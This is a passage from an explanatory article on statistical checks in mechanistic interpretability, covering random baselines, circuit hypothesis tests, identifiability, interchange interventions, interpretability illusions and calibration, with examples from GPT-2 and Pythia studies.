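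In the second task, the probe labelled the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the identity of the word, since a probe that recognises "the" can label it correctly without any further processing by the network.

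In the third task, a probe on Pythia-160M predicted a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After all the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the copies.

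The trained layers add some geography, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors. Pythia learned its word vectors in training too, so comparing it with a null that has random word vectors would have measured all the geography the network had learned. The null with trained word vectors isolates what the later layers contribute, which is what matters for a claim that the network builds up a map of the world as it processes a name.

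### Formal tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced formal hypothesis tests for circuits. It includes a strict test for each of three criteria for an ideal circuit: the circuit performs as well as the full model, the model can't do the task without it, and the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt and calculates the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher. A circuit passes if this share is statistically compatible with a true value between 40% and 60%.

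The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remaining model still depends on the full model's performance across prompts. If it does, the remainder retains some information relevant to the task. The test measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships, and compares the result with values computed after shuffling the prompts.

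The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. The team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to learn how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. For each edge in the original circuit, they then tested the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of those removals. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test rejects this hypothesis after a Bonferroni correction.

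They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a network's weights, so the correct circuit is known. The induction and docstring circuits come from small attention-only models, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 Small. (In the docstring task, the model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.)

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
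|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the circuit as minimal in their main results but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

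The equivalence test is harsh. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%. But the test ignores the size of the difference, so it would fail a circuit that scored just 0.01 below the model on every prompt and pass one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest. Failing the minimality test can also be harmless, because a single superfluous edge is enough to fail a circuit. The share of edges the team could remove with little loss of faithfulness is more informative. It was about 20% for the IOI circuit and about half for the Greater-Than circuit.

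Two flexible tests use random circuits as the null. The sufficiency test used 100 circuits built from random paths through the model to test whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits built this way. To pass at the 5% level, the published circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. Researchers can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the edges. These results are strong evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary collections of parts.

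The other flexible test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

Shi and colleagues found a flaw in this second test when they increased the size of the random circuits. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the published circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set them to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

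### Automated explanations of random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask it to write a short description, such as "words about deadlines". To score the description, they ask a language model to use it to predict when the feature is active on other text. There are three common versions:

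- In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity, so chance is 0.
- In detection scoring, the model picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the model judges whether the feature is really active on the marked tokens.

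Researchers often summarise detection and fuzzing results as the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each model. One version replaced all the weights with noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word.

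In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The control's result suggests that the scores overlapped because a random network can still give each word a consistent vector. This lets an SAE find features for individual words, and a feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is very easy to describe. The score measures how well a description matches a feature's activity, so it can be high even if the network has computed nothing of interest.

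The paper did find a difference between the trained and random networks in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks, whereas features in the random networks were mostly active on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything in a trained network, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing there.

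The overlap also has exceptions. In the smaller Pythia models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games, in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) has a more recent example of a clear gap. Its method looks for features directly in a network's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions of them. However, the study used only one random copy per model, which by the formula above can't give a p-value below 1/2. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap and its repetition across three models.

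In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. The explanation score was a language model's accuracy in sorting 100 passages per feature, half of which activated the feature. In the main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 on a test of whether single features track a known concept, against 0.72 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts by changing features, against 0.72.

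These figures make the SAEs look more random than they were. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was unrelated to the starting point. The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had an explanation score above 0.7. But on the concept test, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched a trained one at 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, one is likely to track the concept by chance. The concept test therefore gives the weakest evidence of the three that an SAE has learned real features, and the editing test gives the strongest.

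Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the SAE with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that a feature with a plausible explanation may fail this test. In their GPT-2 experiments, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had perfect explanation scores, but some unstable features had them too.

A finding and its baseline must be scored with the same procedure to be comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording, and found that choices like these dominate the variation in explanation scores. So an SAE that scores 0.85 in one paper may not be better than a random baseline that scores 0.80 in another.

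### Where p-values mislead

A p-value of 0.048 is calculated by assuming that the null model is right, so it doesn't mean the claim has a 4.8% chance of being false. Suppose researchers test 100 proposed mechanisms, of which 10 are real. If 8 of the real ones and 5% of the other 90 pass the test, then on average 12.5 pass, and 4.5 of those, or 36%, are false. This share depends on how plausible the proposals were before the test, which the p-value doesn't take into account.

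Failing to reject a null is also weak evidence that the null is true. In Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the test finds no significant problem, so less data makes it easier to pass. If the IOI circuit had beaten the model on 2 of only 10 prompts, the equivalence test would have given a p-value of about 0.18, and the circuit would have passed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge they didn't study how often these tests miss a real difference.

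With a lot of data, the opposite problem arises. Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output depends on all of its inputs, so changing any input alters the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a part has no effect is therefore practically always false, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin is about 0.02, so the effect can't be distinguished from zero. With 10,000 prompts, the margin is 0.002 and the effect is highly significant, although it is only 0.14% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to matter and testing whether the effect exceeds that size.

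The p-value itself is no guide to the size. In the independence test, the induction and IOI circuits had the same HSIC of 0.001, but their p-values were 0.669 and 0.01. The Greater-Than circuit had an HSIC that rounds to 0.000 and a p-value of 0.000. (Shi and colleagues didn't add one to the count of shuffled results, which is how a p-value of exactly zero becomes possible.)

A low p-value is also weak evidence for a finding if the null hypothesis is easy to reject. The sentiment probe easily beat random guessing but not a random network. Most random circuits leave out something the task requires, so a circuit can beat them and still be a poor account of the model. The IOI circuit outperformed random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, but it failed all three strict tests.

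Many different explanations can pass even a demanding comparison with random circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found under different, equally defensible analysis choices in one model on one task. These circuits varied less than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42, so the searches were finding something real. Yet the functional agreement between the circuits was 0.015, where 0 is chance. Choosing the circuit with the best score doesn't reliably solve this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran each of several search methods 30 times per task and found that the worse of two equal-sized circuits had the better faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

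To support a claim about a specific mechanism, a researcher needs a null that differs only in lacking that mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared the Name Mover Heads' copying with that of an average head, but an average head may have nothing to do with names. Comparing them with other heads that attend to names just as strongly would be a harder test, because it would separate copying a name from attending to it.

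## Checking whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Even a precise, stable finding that is clearly better than chance can be only one of several explanations that fit the evidence. This happens easily in networks with redundant components.

Suppose a small network takes an input of 0 or 1 and has two neurons, A and B, that each copy it. The network outputs 1 if at least one of the neurons is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting every neuron outside the circuit to 0. With B set to 0, A still carries the input to the output, so a circuit of A alone matches the full network on both inputs. So does a circuit of B alone. The two explanations are incompatible because each leaves out the neuron that the other relies on.

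Ablating single neurons in the full network seems to show nothing. If the researcher disables A, the output stays the same because B still works, and the reverse holds for B. More data doesn't help either, because both circuits keep their perfect scores and the researcher only becomes surer of both. After 300 tests without a mismatch, the 3/n rule puts each circuit's failure rate below 1%, and after 30,000, below 0.01%.

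An explanation is identifiable if, with unlimited evidence of the chosen kind, it would have a lower error than every other candidate. Candidates that tie for the lowest error form an equivalence class.

### Which interventions break the tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses this two-neuron network in an appendix. The four possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both neurons, and neither. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so its error is p, the share of inputs equal to 1. The other three have zero error, so they form an equivalence class under the usual faithfulness test.

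The researcher can distinguish candidate circuits by working out how further interventions would affect each one. A circuit's output changes when the researcher changes a neuron inside it, but not a neuron outside it, because the test holds outside neurons at 0.

| Change | Full network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | input | input | input | input |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | input | 1 |
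| B set to 1 | 1 | input | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | input | 0 | input | input |
| B set to 0 | input | input | 0 | input |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The appendix uses the second and third rows. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone outputs 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons.

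The next two rows show that single ablations are informative if the researcher compares the results with what each circuit implies. If A were the whole mechanism, disabling it would shut off the output, but it doesn't. Changing both neurons together can't distinguish between the three circuits.

Adding questions that an explanation must answer correctly can rule out alternatives, but dropping questions never does, so a researcher can't make an explanation identifiable by dropping some. The interventions to try are obvious in the example. In a large network, a redundant pathway may work only in certain contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals it can be the hardest part of the study.

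When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the right remedy depends on why. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions when the network itself has several sufficient pathways, which it calls overdetermination. Probes and other purely predictive methods more often suffer from underspecification, where many predictors fit the same data, and the main remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed.

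### Compensation after ablation

Neurons A and B are both active all the time, but some backups, like the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 Small, take over only when another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious explanation for backups.

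Compensation can mislead a circuit test. Suppose we change the example so that B copies the input only when A is 0. On ordinary runs B is always 0, because A carries every 1. But the circuit with B alone still gets a perfect score, because the test sets A to 0, which switches B on. The score shows only that B can copy the input. In this case, the researcher can check whether it normally does by reading B's activations on ordinary inputs, without any intervention.

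### Interchange intervention accuracy

Lists of components leave open what each component computes. Researchers often test claims about computation with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the proposed algorithm and say which part of the network holds each of its intermediate variables.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Patch the value of one such part from the source run into the base run.
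4. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
5. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

IIA is the share of input pairs for which they do:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[ network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap ]

The sum runs over N pairs of base and source, and the bracket counts as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

For IOI, the variable might be the position of the repeated name. The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source is the same except that it starts "When John and Mary". In the base, the repeated name comes second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Mary". The swap changes the variable from second to first, so the algorithm answers with the second name, "John". The mapping passes on this pair if the network also answers "John".

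IIA is stricter than the usual faithfulness test. In the two-neuron network, setting A to 1 on an input of 0 is an interchange intervention with a source input of 1, so IIA rules out the circuit containing only B. But IIA evaluates one hypothesis at a time, and two incompatible hypotheses can both score 100%.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where several explanations fit the evidence equally well, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

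They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

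As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Combining any one of these with the untouched earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

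The totals overstate how much the explanations differ. In another XOR network, a single circuit has 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron, and those gates give different outputs only when both of the neuron's inputs are 0, which doesn't occur for any of the four XOR inputs. An intervention that forced both to 0 could distinguish the two interpretations. Other interpretations assign one of two gates to the same neuron, depending on the threshold they use to separate 0 from 1. That neuron seems to have three levels of activation, so part of the ambiguity comes from allowing only two. These points reduce the number of interpretations that matter, but they don't explain why there are 85 working circuits.

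### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To calculate IIA, researchers need a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the mapping until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. DAS normally allows only linear mappings, which rotate the activations and pick out some directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, a perfect mapping exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof needs four further assumptions:

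- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the activations still contain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's output and then select activations that produce it. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

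The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

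Two further results suggest how to detect the problem. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, so the mapping had not learned anything general about the order of names. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings on the largest model, IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. A high IIA is therefore much better evidence if it holds for new names and the same kind of mapping fails on a random network.

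### A patch that opens a new pathway

Linear mappings can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

One example is a network that has three hidden neurons and outputs its input x. The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first holds the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

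Suppose we now patch the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two neurons add up to 5 in the source run and 1 in the current run. The patch makes up the difference of 4 by adding 2 to each neuron, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the network's stored input, but the third neuron still holds 1. The information about the input came from the first neuron, and the patch changed the output through the second.

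Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, and it contributes little to IOI. It has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions that seemed to carry the position of the names, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names.

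| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Causally relevant part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Causally relevant part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If a direction is genuine, removing the part of it that can't affect later computation should make little difference. Removing that part made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. The MLP direction also had a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it, which is another warning sign.

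Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, disagree with this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the genuine direction in the three-neuron network fails the same check. Removing the irrelevant part of the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

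However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than unit length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching the whole line along which it lies. Rescaling the direction to unit length brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5, because only one line of hidden values can affect this network's output. We therefore can't use this network to test whether the check works, and the evidence for it comes from comparisons like the one in GPT-2.

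Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP because the intervention flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they had reported an IIA of around 85% for a reasoning task in another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components may contribute to the same answer, and three components that each shift the difference by half would together change the answer. Requiring a high IIA would have avoided this mistake, but a wrong pathway can also produce a high IIA.

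### Planting a wrong pathway on purpose

In a trained network, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions work for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Their setup resembles a benchmark with known circuits, except that the rest of the network is an ordinary trained model.

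Each added pathway has 24 units. A unit becomes active only when a certain layer's activations go further in some direction than they do on any benchmark prompt, so the models answer those prompts as before. If an intervention pushes the activations past that point, the unit shifts the answer. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and see whether a successful intervention still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

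Checking whether patched activations look unusual failed to catch wrong-pathway successes on the pronoun task. Liu and Chen scored detectors by how often they ranked a random wrong-pathway success above a random genuine one (0.5 is chance). Measures based on distance from nearby ordinary activations scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-pathway successes looked more natural than the genuine ones, perhaps because the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes change the answer.

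Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happens after the patch. Their test reruns the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range. Those scores make the test look better than it is, because it checks for exactly what these pathways do. When Liu and Chen designed the pathways so that every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that considers combinations of neurons raised most of these scores, but it was still at chance on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

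DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the more detectable kinds of planted pathway provided most of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On subject–verb agreement, planted pathways did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 Small but in 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. For pronouns in GPT-2 Small, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen did not try the penalty on other models.

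These results show that DAS will use a shortcut if one exists, but not how often shortcuts exist in ordinary models. In the four models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions, for which the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. In the models with planted pathways, the test had caught 80% to 94% of the detectable kinds of wrong-pathway success but at most 2.6% of the subtle kind. The 0.8% rate therefore suggests that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on the detectable kinds of wrong pathway, but the subtle kind could still be common.

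### When the score picks the worse circuit

A score that can't single out the right circuit might still identify the better of two. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* first tested this without automated search, so that a wrong choice couldn't result from a poor search. The study took published circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, and replaced some of their components with others, keeping each circuit the same size.

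For each pair of circuits, the study compared faithfulness on 100 prompts with performance on 100 others. Performance usually meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. When the test replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. When the test replaced them with zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs on Greater-Than, and the circuit with the better score was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

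In half of the wrong choices in the first result, the difference in performance was at most one percentage point, or one prompt in the test set. Only 333 of the 2,879 cases had a gap of at least five points. Sampling noise may explain many of the rest, which makes the result less worrying. Noise can't explain the failures with zeros, which supports the advice to avoid zero ablation.

The study attributes the wrong choices to context. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this explanation, the study restored some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. This corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 pairs, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. But the search for which signals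 to restore tried up to 50 combinations per pair and was guided by knowledge of which circuit was better. The results show that small changes in context can reverse a ranking, but not how to choose which signals to restore without that knowledge.

### Realism, simplicity and restricted mappings

Some researchers hold that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can prove which. This realist view is compatible with everything above. The wiring of the two-neuron network is definite, and the explanations tie only because the faithfulness test is too weak to distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since they want the one true explanation and not just a useful one.

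Realism is harder to defend for more abstract descriptions, because several of them may be true at once. Makelov and colleagues note that after a change of coordinates in their three-neuron network, the illusory direction takes the role of the genuine one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. On that view, a tie between explanations still matters when they disagree about the effect of something people plan to do. For example, someone who deletes neuron A to remove a behaviour needs to know about neuron B.

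Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation that fits, but this doesn't work in the two-neuron network. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that treats the two neurons alike will score them equally. Preferring smaller circuits would also rule out the circuit with both neurons, which is the only one that passes further tests. Sparsity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss an explanation. Simplicity is more useful for probes, where the usual problem is too much flexibility.

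Restricting the mapping to linear functions would have avoided the perfect scores on random networks, but DAS also failed with linear directions in experiments by Makelov and colleagues and by Liu and Chen. Networks may also store some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to think that the relevant features are linear, but say they have no principled rule for other cases. A researcher who uses a linear mapping should therefore report linearity as an assumption behind the result.

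### Reporting an equivalence class

When the evidence leaves a tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class. For the two-neuron network under the faithfulness test, the report would be that either pathway is sufficient and the data are consistent with both. With real scores, exact ties are rare, so a researcher needs a procedure such as this:

1. Decide in advance how small a difference in score counts as a tie.
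2. Collect candidates from repeated searches, different settings and deliberate variations on the best circuit.
3. Keep every candidate that the data can't show to be worse than the best one by more than the chosen difference.
4. State what all the remaining candidates have in common, and make the main claim only about that.
5. Name an intervention on which they disagree, and run it if possible.

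For the IOI circuit, the result might look like this:

Two circuits that contain the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads are about equally faithful under mean ablation, though only one includes the Backup and Negative Name Movers. They imply different results when the regular Name Movers fail. In that case, the full model loses only 5% of its performance, which favours the circuit with the backups.

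The candidates should include circuits of different kinds where possible. Bootstrap searches show how a result varies with the prompts, but a hundred runs of one method may all miss the same circuits. More circuits may therefore fit the evidence than the report lists, so it should say how the researchers searched. If there are thousands of candidates, they can list how many contain each component, but that frequency depends on the search and isn't the probability that the component belongs to the mechanism.

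A tie also limits how confident anyone can be in a single candidate. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that exactly one of three tied circuits is correct and had no reason to prefer any of them beforehand. If the evidence is equally probable under all three, the Bayes factor between any two is 1, so the researcher should have 30% credence in each circuit, however narrow the interval around their shared score.

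## Checking confidence against known answers

A faithfulness score of 0.95 doesn't mean that a circuit has a 95% chance of being right, because two incompatible circuits can both score 0.95. A "circuit" that contains the whole network always scores 1, whatever the mechanism is.

Researchers need a track record to turn a score into a credence. Suppose they run their method on many networks whose mechanisms they already know, and 40 of the resulting circuits score close to 0.95. If 22 of the 40 are correct, their credence in a new circuit with that score should be about 55%, provided the new network resembles the old ones. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as correct, such as a circuit that includes at least 90% of the true edges and few others.

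### Calibration error and the Brier score

Credences are calibrated if claims held at 80% turn out to be true 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If a research group makes 100 claims with 80% credence each and 65 prove true, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation if the claims are independent, because the standard deviation of the number of true claims would be only 4. If 13 out of 20 had proved true, which is also 65%, luck would be hard to rule out.

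When credences vary, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the claims into bins by credence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share true in bin b − average credence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. The group's ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each credence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

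Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The group scores 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25, the same as it would have with a credence of 50% on every claim. It would have scored 0.2275 with a credence of 65% on every claim.

A constant 65% would also have reduced the ECE to zero, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to rely on. Suppose a second group gives 90% to half of the same claims, of which 45 are true, and 40% to the other half, of which 20 are true. This group is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.165 is lower than the constant guess's because it discriminates between true and false claims. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a random true claim has a higher credence than a random false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant guess and 0.77 for the second group.

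### Networks built around a known circuit

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to build it in, as the Tracr compiler does. It produces transformers from programs in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. The compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have none of the overlapping feature directions that trained networks are thought to have.

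In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to implement known circuits. The collection has 86 small transformers, nearly all based on programs compiled with Tracr, plus a simplified version of IOI. The training procedure copies internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another. If the patched part belongs to the circuit, the output has to change just as it does in the compiled network. If the part lies outside the circuit, the output has to stay correct for the original input. In networks trained without this second requirement, parts outside the circuit also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until each met both requirements on every validation example.

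The resulting weights have a distribution much closer to that of ordinary trained networks. However, when Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuits to zero, some of these changes affected the output. They acknowledge this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but also note that zero ablation is unreliable.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one network with a built-in IOI circuit and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark grades circuit-finding methods on them by faithfulness. It builds circuits of ten sizes from each method's ranking of edges and calculates two measures across those sizes. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. The circuit performance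 ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, so it rewards circuits that outperform the full model.

MIB also uses interchange intervention accuracy to test methods that look inside a model for a variable from a proposed algorithm. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, DAS reached at most 35% in Google's Gemma-2 2B and 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. DAS may have missed the variable, or the models may add in some other way. Telling these explanations apart would require a network whose algorithm is known.

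### What search methods score

On InterpBench, the most accurate methods were EAP-IG and ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Plain EAP did poorly. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on 16 known circuits, along with two methods of their own. They scored each method by its AUROC for ranking the true circuit's edges above the others. EAP-IG had the highest median, just ahead of the two new methods, whose medians were 0.950 and 0.946.

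MIB allows a rough comparison between faithfulness and correctness. The table shows some of the results of Mueller and colleagues for IOI.

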